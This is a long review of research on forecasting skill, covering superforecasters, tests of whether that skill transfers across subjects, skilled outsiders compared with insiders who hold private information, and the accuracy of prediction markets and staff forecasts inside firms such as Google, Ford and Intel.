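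In the first survey, 77% of superforecasters chose the more informative of two medical tests rather than the one more likely to confirm the leading diagnosis, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. On a puzzle about which evidence to collect, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Overall, superforecasters did as well as or better than the other groups on every standard. Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score, which had a correlation of 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After they corrected for imprecise measurement, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.84.

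Some of the gap may come from education and practice. About two thirds of superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, while the undergraduates were 20 years old on average. In the second survey, only about half of the invited forecasters replied.

The tests are also very different from workplace questions. The breast cancer problem has one right answer and supplies every number needed to reach it. A manager who wants to know whether a product will ship must work out which numbers matter and then find them, sometimes from colleagues who would rather not share them. Someone who does well on these tests will probably combine evidence properly, but the tests don't measure how well they gather it.

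### What predicts who will forecast well

IARPA later ran a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used its 2018 and 2019 seasons to compare ability tests with track records. The first season had 188 questions and 326 active volunteers. The second had 398 questions and 547 people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All participants took reasoning tests and a current affairs quiz before they started.

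Himmelstein and colleagues split each season's questions by date. Accuracy on the earlier questions correlated with accuracy on the later ones at 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers, depending on the scoring method, and at 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid forecasters. Scores on single reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at only about 0.1 to 0.3. Education helped predict accuracy among the volunteers but not among the paid group, few of whom had degrees.

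Tests were most useful at the start, when nobody had a track record. After about 20 questions, past performance predicted later accuracy better. In the first season, the number of forecasts people had made was initially the useful part of their past performance, and their accuracy became the better guide only after about 40 questions. By 80 questions, the best model using track records explained 57% of the differences in volunteers' later accuracy, compared with 14% for a model using only tests and personal background.

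To compare a wider range of signals, Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 papers, with a median size of only 0.23. Because the papers measured accuracy in too many different ways for a fair comparison, the two researchers recalculated the main signals for 515 people from the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone. The table gives each signal's correlation with accuracy. When a signal came from a person's forecasts, they measured accuracy on a separate half of that person's questions. A positive correlation means that higher values of the signal go with better forecasts.

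| Signal | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Staying close to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness, by the person's own account | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Expertise, by the person's own account | 0 |
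| Conscientiousness, by the person's own account | −0.13 |

The signals a firm can read off a CV were therefore the least useful. Tetlock had similarly found that the political experts whom governments, businesses and the media consulted most often tended to be more overconfident.

Some of the better signals of skill might not work inside a firm. Staying close to the crowd is a good sign when everyone reads the same news, but on the product launch, an engineer who knew about a failed test would be far from the crowd and right. Frequent small revisions suit a question about a war, where there is news every day, but a project team may produce only one status report a month.

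Most people in the same data were fairly well calibrated, and the best forecasters stood out by their discrimination, in the Brier score's sense. Discrimination on one half of a person's questions had a correlation of 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, against 0.36 for calibration. This makes transfer less likely, because discrimination is more likely than calibration to need private information.

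### From one subject to another

The most direct test of whether forecasting skill carries across subjects comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which experts made forecasts inside and outside their specialties. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Between short-term and long-term questions, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.44. Experts' relative standing therefore changed more with the subject than with the time span, though those who did well in their specialties still tended to do better outside them. Luck lowers all of these correlations, so skill probably carries over better than they suggest. But even the questions outside an expert's specialty were about public affairs, so the change of subject was much smaller than going from elections to whether a supplier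 will deliver a part late.

Some of the habits behind good forecasts seem to carry over. Karvetski and colleagues had an AI model rate more than 55,000 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as looking at past cases or oversimplifying the problem. They built a formula to predict accuracy from these ratings, then applied it unchanged to a later study with different forecasters, questions and answer format. Its scores correlated at 0.46 with people's accuracy in the new study, compared with 0.51 in the original tournament. The formula was better at identifying weak forecasters than at separating the good from the very best, so a firm might use it to decide whose forecasts to discount.

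People's absolute accuracy varies a great deal by field. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* combines 29 studies in which 1,032 people made judgments on 43 tasks. The correlation between their judgments and the truth averaged 0.42, but it was 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in a group of other professions. Different people did the different tasks, so this doesn't show that a good judge in one field would be a poor one in another. But it does suggest that a firm shouldn't expect a forecaster to be as accurate as usual in a new field, even if the person still outperforms colleagues.

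One likely reason for the variation is feedback. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it, as meteorologists and racetrack bookmakers do. Researchers have found that parole officers, judges and investment managers make inaccurate predictions. Managers who hire people or develop products look more like the second group, since they may make only a few such decisions a year and wait a long time for the results.

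### Superforecasters and AI progress

The clearest failure of transfer concerns AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The institute describes the results so far in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and in a shorter post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests of ability, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

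| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on every question.

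The same thing happened on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute later set up to forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

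Specialists also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026.

Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests what general forecasting skill lacked here. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is usually sensible, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, at low scores, steady progress multiplies a benchmark result rather than adding to it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who had studied how benchmark scores rise over time were more likely to know this.

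Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also gives some evidence of the reverse failure, arguing that people with good records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and roughly how large the biggest training run of 2024 would be. Kokotajlo also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, which mostly didn't happen. This evidence is mainly one person's record, and politics may be harder for everyone to predict, but it fits the idea that part of a good record comes from knowing which method suits the subject.

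Superforecasters can reasonably reply that their misses on the four AI questions prove little, because the sample is small and the questions weren't independent. Anyone who expected progress to slow down would have missed all four. By a rough calculation, if the four results had been unrelated, they would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. If they all depended on whether AI kept improving quickly, they amount to roughly one miss and are only two to four times as likely.

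The tournament's other results support this reply. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. On green technology, the superforecasters were closer to the truth than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The same caution about rapid change may have helped the superforecasters on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, so caution was generally a good policy in this tournament.

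The later panel weakens the reply somewhat, because superforecasters still lagged behind the experts even though, by 2025, they could see that AI had already exceeded many earlier predictions. But this was the same trend, so it hardly counts as a second, independent failure. Correlated errors would also be harmful in a firm. If ten launches depend on one new technology, a forecaster who misjudges it will be wrong about all ten, however good their record elsewhere.

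### How much of the skill is general

The general part of forecasting skill seems to be handling probabilities correctly, looking at past cases, revising forecasts often in small steps and putting in effort. This general skill lasts for years and shows up in laboratory tests and on new sets of public questions. The subject-specific part is knowing which facts or trends will decide the outcome, and it probably accounts for much of the difference between competent and outstanding forecasters.

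The best available estimate for a change of subject comes from Tetlock's experts, whose accuracy on one subject had a correlation of roughly 0.35 with their accuracy on another. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people on one subject will also be better on the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is only a little more informative than a set of reasoning tests, which had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, though the two figures come from different groups of people. A firm could therefore use public rankings to find people worth trying out, but it would be unwise to use them to choose between two strong candidates. The correlation could be lower still for internal questions, because the forecasters in these studies were predicting public events and didn't need anyone's private information.

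## Can skilled outsiders match insiders with private information?

A skilled forecaster who takes on a firm's internal questions usually starts without the facts its employees have. Whether general skill can make up for that depends on how much of the answer an outsider could find out.

### A model of skill and information

Suppose a firm wants to forecast the final cost of a project. Some of the relevant information is public, such as what similar projects cost and where steel prices are heading. Some is known only inside the firm, such as a supplier's warning that it will miss a delivery. The remaining uncertainty is noise, which nobody can foresee. Assume that the three are independent, and that public information accounts for 30% of the variance (a measure of how widely costs spread around their average), private information for 25% and noise for 45%.

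Each forecaster's error is the share of the variance that their forecasts fail to explain, so someone who always predicts the average has an error of 1. A skilled outsider who captures 90% of what public information can explain accounts for 0.9 × 30% = 27% of the variance, which leaves an error of 0.73. An insider with no practice in forecasting might capture only 40% of what public information can explain but 60% of what private information can. The insider then accounts for 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 25% = 27% of the variance and has the same error of 0.73.

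The table repeats the calculation for a question that depends less on private information and for one that depends more on it. The last row is for someone with the outsider's skill and the insider's facts.

| | Public 45%, private 10% | Public 30%, private 25% | Public 15%, private 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsider | 0.595 | 0.73 | 0.865 |
| Ordinary insider | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 0.535 | 0.58 | 0.625 |

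At these levels of skill, the outsider forecasts better whenever the private part is less than five sixths the size of the public part. A firm should therefore send outsiders its questions about rivals, regulators and demand, and ask its own staff whether the software will pass its tests. The better forecaster for a question can change over time. Two years before a launch, employees may know little beyond what a study of similar launches would show, but a month before, a few engineers have seen the test results.

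The outsider in the middle column has almost no room to improve, because even perfect use of the public part leaves an error of 0.70. The insider has plenty of room, since training that raised their use of the public part from 40% to 70% would cut their error to 0.64, which no outsider could match without being told the private facts. Giving those facts to the skilled outsider would lower the error further, to 0.58.

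The weakest assumption is that the parts are independent. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, describes an investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders. If an AI system can infer likely sales from published reports, the visit adds less. Shimao gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, identical financial data on 50 company quarters, then varied a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. With past share returns in the data, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate. The effect is small, but it suggests that information should count as private only if a good analyst couldn't work it out from public data. A supplier's late delivery, for example, may already be visible in the supplier's own results.

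### Volunteers against analysts with secrets

The best real test comes from the US intelligence agencies, which opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there, trading for points rather than money. These traders had access to classified information, while the Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered many of the same questions in IARPA's tournament without it.

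Seth Goldstein, the IARPA program manager, and three colleagues compared the two groups in an unpublished 2015 paper, using 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market, according to *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for the company Good Judgment. The underlying Brier scores were about 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the market.

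This comparison changed both the forecasters and the method of combining their forecasts into a single number. The result may therefore not be due to skill alone, though it appears to fit the left-hand column of the table, where the public part is large and skill matters more than private information.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, Leech and Yagudin (2022) point out that Goldstein and colleagues also scored the volunteers in other ways. A separate prediction market in which some volunteers traded did about as well as the classified one. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. Outsiders from much the same pool beat the insiders, tied with them or lost to them, depending on the method.

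The winning method, an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, took each selected volunteer's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with better track records, more expertise and higher scores on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. One simple way to do this is to square the odds, which turns a forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, into 49 to 9, or about 84%. In the seminar *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock explains that extremizing is more justified when forecasters draw on different evidence, because several separate reasons to expect an event make it likelier than any one of them does. He adds that extremizing brought ordinary volunteers almost level with superforecasters in many cases, but did little for superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

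Goldstein and colleagues tried many methods and reported the most accurate, which slightly overstates its accuracy, though several others came within 2% of it. A more serious problem is that nobody ran the same algorithm on the intelligence analysts' own probabilities. Leech and Yagudin think this might have closed the gap between the analysts and the outside forecasters.

Another experiment makes this plausible. In *Are markets more accurate than polls*, participants had to state their probability for a geopolitical event before each trade. When the researchers combined these probabilities using algorithms that had worked before, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that the prices didn't reflect. Prices in the classified market probably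 also missed some of what its traders knew.

There is also evidence that it mattered who was forecasting. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that the advantage of elite crowds over other crowds is substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly. All Surveys Logit included several dozen superforecasters as well as thousands of ordinary volunteers, so some of the 34.7% may reflect the superforecasters' skill. A year after Goldstein's comparison, the project opened a market for superforecasters only. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say its accuracy was not significantly different from the algorithm's on the same questions. This hints that superforecasters would also have beaten the classified market, but it is an inference from two different years, without a direct comparison.

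The most informative result for an organization is probably the tie between the two markets. Both used roughly the same method, and access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage. Under the model, either the secrets added little to what newspapers had already reported or the analysts used them badly, and the scores don't show which.

The second explanation has some support. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, said experiments have found that people give secret information more weight because it is secret. He also doubted that the traders were forecasting in their areas of expertise, because analysts chose their own questions. A specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the ruble for fun. He added that a classified market is bound to have too few traders.

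### Where the 30% came from

Goldstein and colleagues did not find, as people often repeat, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 25% or 30%. The figure first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on November 1, 2013. Ignatius cited a participant in the project as saying that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder whether Ignatius had seen results from the previous year.

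In 2015 Tetlock put the figure at "25 or 30 percent" and credited it to Ignatius, saying he could discuss it only because the column had made it public. He described it as the Good Judgment Project's lead over the classified market and did not attribute it to superforecasters alone. AI Impacts later quoted his sentence without mentioning the column. By 2017 Mellers and colleagues, who ran the project, were citing Goldstein's paper for the claim that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. Good Judgment has since confirmed that the paper included no group of only superforecasters. A copy of the company's track-record page on the Longterm Wiki nonetheless says that it was over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts.

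The measured result is only that a weighted combination of many volunteers' forecasts, moved closer to 0% or 100%, had a Brier score about a third lower than the price in one thinly traded market. That is very little help to a manager deciding whether to trust one hired superforecaster over one experienced employee.

### Analysts' reports against their own market

Intelligence agencies, like ordinary companies, mostly convey their forecasts in written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the accuracy of 41 such reports with that of the classified market. Each report gave the joint view of respected experts from several agencies. The researchers turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Because the wording included phrases like "we cannot rule out", five experienced analysts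 estimated the probabilities the reports implied.

The market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average, and the reports' by 0.416, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gives 0.5. Fresher news doesn't seem to explain most of the market's lead, although questions went up between 13 and 237 days after a report came out. The lead was largest for the shortest delays and almost vanished for delays of more than 50 days. Asking readers to take recent events into account reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

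Both sides here were insiders, so the gap is about how an organization collects what its people know. Much of it may come from vague reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Readers would probably disagree in the same way about a status report that calls a project "broadly on track."

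Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argues that the study didn't really measure the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts first and then found it hard to set them aside. Those forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their readings of the reports. The reader whose own forecasts were best had an average Brier score of 0.145, and the worst had 0.362, so the reports' apparent quality depended on who read them.

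Mandel also found that the five readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market before they opened the reports, with a Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188. After reading the reports they scored 0.150, marginally better than the market. The improvement seems to be a rough measure of how much inside information and expert analysis help a competent forecaster, but a shaky one. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate after reading and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, when readers moved their forecasts in the opposite direction to the report's conclusion, they were right 32 times out of 37. They seem to have found the facts in the reports more useful than the predictions, which is a reason to give an outside forecaster the project file as well as the manager's estimate.

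### Forecasters against experts in other fields

Few researchers have compared skilled generalists with experts outside intelligence work. Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that selected forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found surprisingly few good comparisons with experts. In some studies the experts had aims besides accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to form a crowd. The best study found forecasters and health professionals about equally accurate. Only an unpublished extension of another study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

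Leech checked Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* and reported that its "dilettantes" were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their specialties. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. The book therefore does not show that amateurs matched experts, though many readers remember it that way.

These results fit the model if much of the relevant information in health and politics is public, so a doctor and a diligent generalist can both read it. They also suggest that the gap between the two groups often comes from practice. Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise, basic training and regular forecasting are enough to match the best forecasters, though they give this only a 33% probability. If they are right, a firm could train some of its own engineers. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied under the review that clients shouldn't have to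 choose between forecasters and experts, and that the two do best together. He has a business interest in this view, but the bottom row of the table supports it.

### From intelligence agencies to firms

Intelligence analysts, even those with intercepts, usually forecast what a foreign government or armed group will do, and they don't work there. An employee forecasting a launch at their own organization may have run the failed test or sat in the meeting that set the deadline. An employee's private information is therefore likely to resolve more of the uncertainty than an analyst's.

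The questions also favored people who read the news. A typical one in Stastny and Lehner's study asked about an event that administrators could confirm from BBC News, Reuters or The Economist. Reporters who can see an outcome can often see the events leading up to it too. Newspapers don't cover internal questions such as when a part will be delivered. The tournament's questions fit the left-hand column of the table reasonably well, while many internal questions belong in the middle or on the right.

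A firm would also struggle to copy the winning method. The project's algorithm weighted and combined forecasts from thousands of volunteers, but a company bound by confidentiality might hire only five outsiders. Their combined forecast would draw on less varied evidence, so extremizing it would be riskier.

Outsiders might do better against insiders in a firm than against intelligence analysts. Analysts study evidence for a living, and the classified market drew those who enjoyed forecasting. Few product managers have that practice, so they may make poorer use of public information than the analysts did, and they have more reason to be optimistic.

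Parisi reported in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (September 2026) that employees of KPMG and Google allegedly used inside information to make money on public prediction markets. Kalshi has announced that it will make users name their employer before betting on sensitive matters, such as a company's financial results, and will block trades accordingly. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have added rules on prediction markets to their staff handbooks. If the allegations are true, the KPMG and Google employees didn't need to be better forecasters than the people they bet against, because they had information the others lacked. Such cases come to light only when someone knew enough to bet, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary employees have information that good.

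## How accurate prediction markets and staff forecasts inside organizations have been

The New York Times reported in 2008 that dozens of large companies were testing prediction markets, mostly in one or two departments. Few released enough data to show how accurate their employees' bets were. The published comparisons mostly cover numbers such as next month's sales, where markets have usually beaten the official forecast, often by a small margin. There is much less evidence on deadlines, and Google's employees were far too optimistic about them.

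### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard and Intel

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 small markets that Hewlett-Packard ran with Caltech between 1996 and 1999. Employees predicted the size of their profit-sharing bonus in one market and monthly sales of particular products, usually three months ahead, in the others. They traded contracts that each covered one of eight to ten ranges of possible results.

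Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance and knew something about big clients, prices or competitors. The organizers added about five people from the company's research laboratories, who knew little about the products, so that the others would have someone to trade with. Each market ran for a week and was open only at lunchtime and overnight, because managers did not want trading to distract people from their work.

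Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12 results, and the prediction market was more accurate on six of them. But the official forecasts missed by about 22% on average, only slightly more than the markets' 20%. For one product, the company forecast sales of 1,838 units, the market forecast about 1,794, and customers bought 1,152. The traders apparently made the same mistake as the official forecasters.

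The markets did better at predicting whether the result would be above or below the official forecast. They were right all eight times, although one of those forecasts was off by only two units in 1,788. Chen and Plott also found that the 12 results were consistent with the probabilities implied by the prices, but a test on 12 results would detect only very large errors.

The official forecast was also an odd benchmark because Hewlett-Packard used it to set sales quotas and pay, so it was partly a target. Chen and Plott heard that staff had also used the market's activity when preparing official forecasts, which would make the two sets of forecasts more alike.

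At the chip maker Intel, customer reports picked up bias as they passed through sales, marketing and planning teams. Midas Oracle's *Intel Business Case*, a blog post, reproduces parts of a 2007 article by Jay Hopman of Intel about an attempt to fix this. After about 18 months of pilots, the employees' forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones and had up to 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts came within 2.7% of actual sales. The official forecasts were already only a few percent off, so even cutting the error by 20% made little difference in units sold. Hopman noted that the two sets of forecasts were not independent. Hanson commented under the post that he would have liked to know how many markets Intel had run and whether the official forecasters could see the prices.

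The economists Benjamin Gillen, Charles Plott and Matthew Shum later studied a longer test at Intel. Their system worked somewhat like a racetrack pool, in which everyone who backed the winner shares the money, so a correct bet on an unpopular range of sales earned a larger share. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014) reports that its forecasts beat Intel's official ones 59% of the time. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the test covered 46 combinations of product and period. If the 59% refers to those, the employees' forecasts were better about 27 times and worse 19 times, and a coin toss would do at least that well about 15% of the time. The published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, stresses that the forecasts were most accurate a short time ahead, when sales staff would already know about many of the orders.

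### Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had data on much larger markets, including one that ran for nearly five years. They call Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and synthetic fibers, only "Firm X" in the published version of their study (2015).

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
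| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Questions about the company itself | about half | all | none |
| Rival forecast | ranges set with product managers | Ford's sales experts | ranges and thresholds set with experts |
| Market's squared error against the rival | about a quarter lower | about a quarter lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Reducing squared error by a quarter shrinks the typical miss by less than a quarter. If Ford's experts typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 860.

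Ford's experts were the market's strongest competitors. The company relies on their weekly sales forecasts to plan parts and production. Most employees who traded could not see those forecasts, so the market's lead is unlikely to come from traders copying them. But the comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would appear by luck about one time in ten. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that the best combination of the two forecasts would put about two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the experts, which suggests that the experts had information not reflected in the market's forecasts. A firm in Ford's position would probably do better to average the two forecasts than to replace one with the other.

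Google's result is statistically stronger, but its market was compared with a weaker benchmark. Google had no formal forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the ranges that product managers had helped to set when the market opened. A manager who spends a few minutes dividing the possible number of future Gmail users into five equally likely ranges probably puts in less effort than an expert whose forecast will determine how many trucks to build.

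Koch's markets covered essentially public questions, such as the unemployment rate, the price of spandex in China and the result of the presidential election, and the market prices were well calibrated from the beginning. Koch invited only 58 people, chosen for their expertise, and 57 of them took part, averaging about 220 trades each, compared with ten at Ford. Koch gave no prizes but publicized the names of the best traders. The manager who started the market mainly wanted to stop colleagues from saying that something "will" or "won't" happen.

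### Optimism about the company's own projects

Google's prediction market provides the clearest evidence of how forecasts change when people forecast their own organization, because the same employees traded on both company matters and outside news. Cowgill and Zitzewitz classified possible outcomes as good or bad for Google, then compared market prices with what happened.

| Subject of the Google market | Markets | Average price of good outcomes |
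|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points too high |
| News from outside the company | 42 | 11 points too low |

Only the first and last figures are too large to put down to chance. Employees were therefore most optimistic about the results they had most control over. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found stronger optimism in markets with only two outcomes, such as whether a team would meet a deadline. Traders paid an average price that implied a 46% chance of the good outcome, which happened only 20% of the time. Both percentages count each trade once, so heavily traded questions affect them most.

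Prices set by Google's traders tended to stray too far from an even split between the possible outcomes, and this error was largest for questions about outside news. On those questions, a price ten points above an even split was typically about five points too high. The traders made a different mistake on questions about company projects, but their forecasts there were not uniformly worse.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the optimism to inexperience and mood, as well as to employees' wish to make their own projects look healthy. Newly hired employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were the most optimistic. They may have read deadlines as predictions, whereas Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet only about 65% of the time. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of good outcomes rose by three or four points. The effect was gone two days later,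 which suggests that it came from mood, since real news about the company's prospects would have had a more lasting effect.

The optimism shrank with practice, from about 21 points when the market opened in 2005 to zero by late 2007. Experienced traders bet against the optimism and made money, and unsuccessful traders tended to leave. Bad luck at the company probably doesn't explain the early errors, because Google's share price more than tripled over the same period.

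Ford's markets on whether new car features would be popular enough with a focus group were the least accurate that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Every feature started at 50%. The market did reasonably well on the most popular features, but those that divided employees stayed at middling prices, and almost none of them went on to pass. Contracts were overpriced by about 11 points on average. These results cover only 48 features and the first 15 days, because Ford then changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the market's own final price. After that, traders were guessing what other traders would think, so it is unknown whether they would have learned to forecast focus groups. Anyone who was hopeful about a feature had to buy, so the high prices may partly reflect a preference for buying over selling. The abstract of the published article mentions optimism only at Google.

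In the best-known success on a deadline, an internal market at the engineering company Siemens predicted that the firm would definitely miss a software deadline, even though its planning tools suggested that it could meet it, according to an account quoted by Yagudin and colleagues. A firm would want this kind of warning about a product launch, but this is one project. At Google, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market with managers only on numbers such as user counts, not on deadlines. Google's market prices on deadlines were too optimistic, but they may still have been more accurate than the project managers' own estimates.

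### Who traded well

At Google, Ford and Koch, people who had made money on earlier questions tended to make money on later ones. The less successful traders at Google and Ford were also more likely to stop trading, which raised the average level of skill. Only 36% of Google's traders in one quarter traded again in the next, whereas almost everyone at Koch kept trading.

In Google's markets on its own projects, members of the project team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades. They tended to bet on the good outcome and earned no more than other traders. This counts against Hanson's view that a market will draw bad news out of insiders. They may have been overconfident or may have wanted to impress management. Programmers who worked on other projects traded against them and earned more. A firm that restricts a market to the project team, perhaps to protect a secret, may exclude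 the people who would correct the team's optimism.

The opinions of Google's 1,465 traders were also not independent. Cowgill and colleagues found that people with neighboring desks tended to hold similar bets. Employees moved desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Bets matched those of current and recent neighbors but not those of future ones, so people were probably picking up opinions from whoever sat nearby.

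No published study shows whether employees who forecast well on other subjects also forecast well on company matters. Google's market was well suited to testing this because the researchers could follow each trader across questions, and about a third of the questions were "fun" ones, such as the reviews of a *Star Wars* film, gasoline prices and the interest rate set by the US central bank. Employees made 29,122 trades on these and 41,584 on the rest. But when the researchers tested whether traders' success lasted, they pooled all subjects, so the result doesn't separate traders who did well on both films and gasoline prices from those who did well on both films and product launches.

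Cowgill and colleagues compared the fun and serious questions as groups. Traders overpriced favorites by about the same amount in both, and days with heavy trading on fun questions also had heavy trading on serious ones, so the fun questions probably attracted people to the market. Neither result shows whether individuals who forecast well on fun questions also did so on serious ones. The studies of Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Ford could not have tested this, because employees there forecast only company figures.

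Trading profits in Google's internal prediction market are an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. One employee wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades. Many of its trades exploited moments when the prices of all the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%, which earns money without any opinion about what will happen. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to separate people who knew more from people who traded better.

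### Google's second market

Google started another internal market, Gleangen, in 2020. Its creator, Dan Schwarz, says more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 forecasts on it. The first market had fewer than 1,500 traders in two and a half years. Gleangen's forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, which suggests that volunteers using play money can produce sensible probabilities without the early optimism seen in 2005.

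Gleangen was popular with forecasters, but its forecasts rarely reached the people making decisions, probably because employees built it on their own initiative, outside the process in which managers set goals and budgets. The first market's questions covered those goals, and its prices appeared on the home page of the internal website, where executives could hardly miss them.

### Staff forecasts without a market

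Some organizations simply ask staff for probabilities and score them. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has its staff predict the results of the grants they recommend, such as whether a charity will reach a milestone within a year. *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) covers more than 700 of these predictions that had come due. The staff were fairly well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they said they were at least 90% sure.

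Their average Brier score was about 0.22, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Staff may have been poor at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, or they may have chosen to predict things that were close to toss-ups. Nobody else forecast the same grants, so there is no comparison to show which. Staff also usually judged the outcomes of their own predictions, and may have been generous when a milestone was vague. The calibration result is still useful, because staff were forecasting projects they had argued for and might have been expected to be as optimistic as Google's teams.

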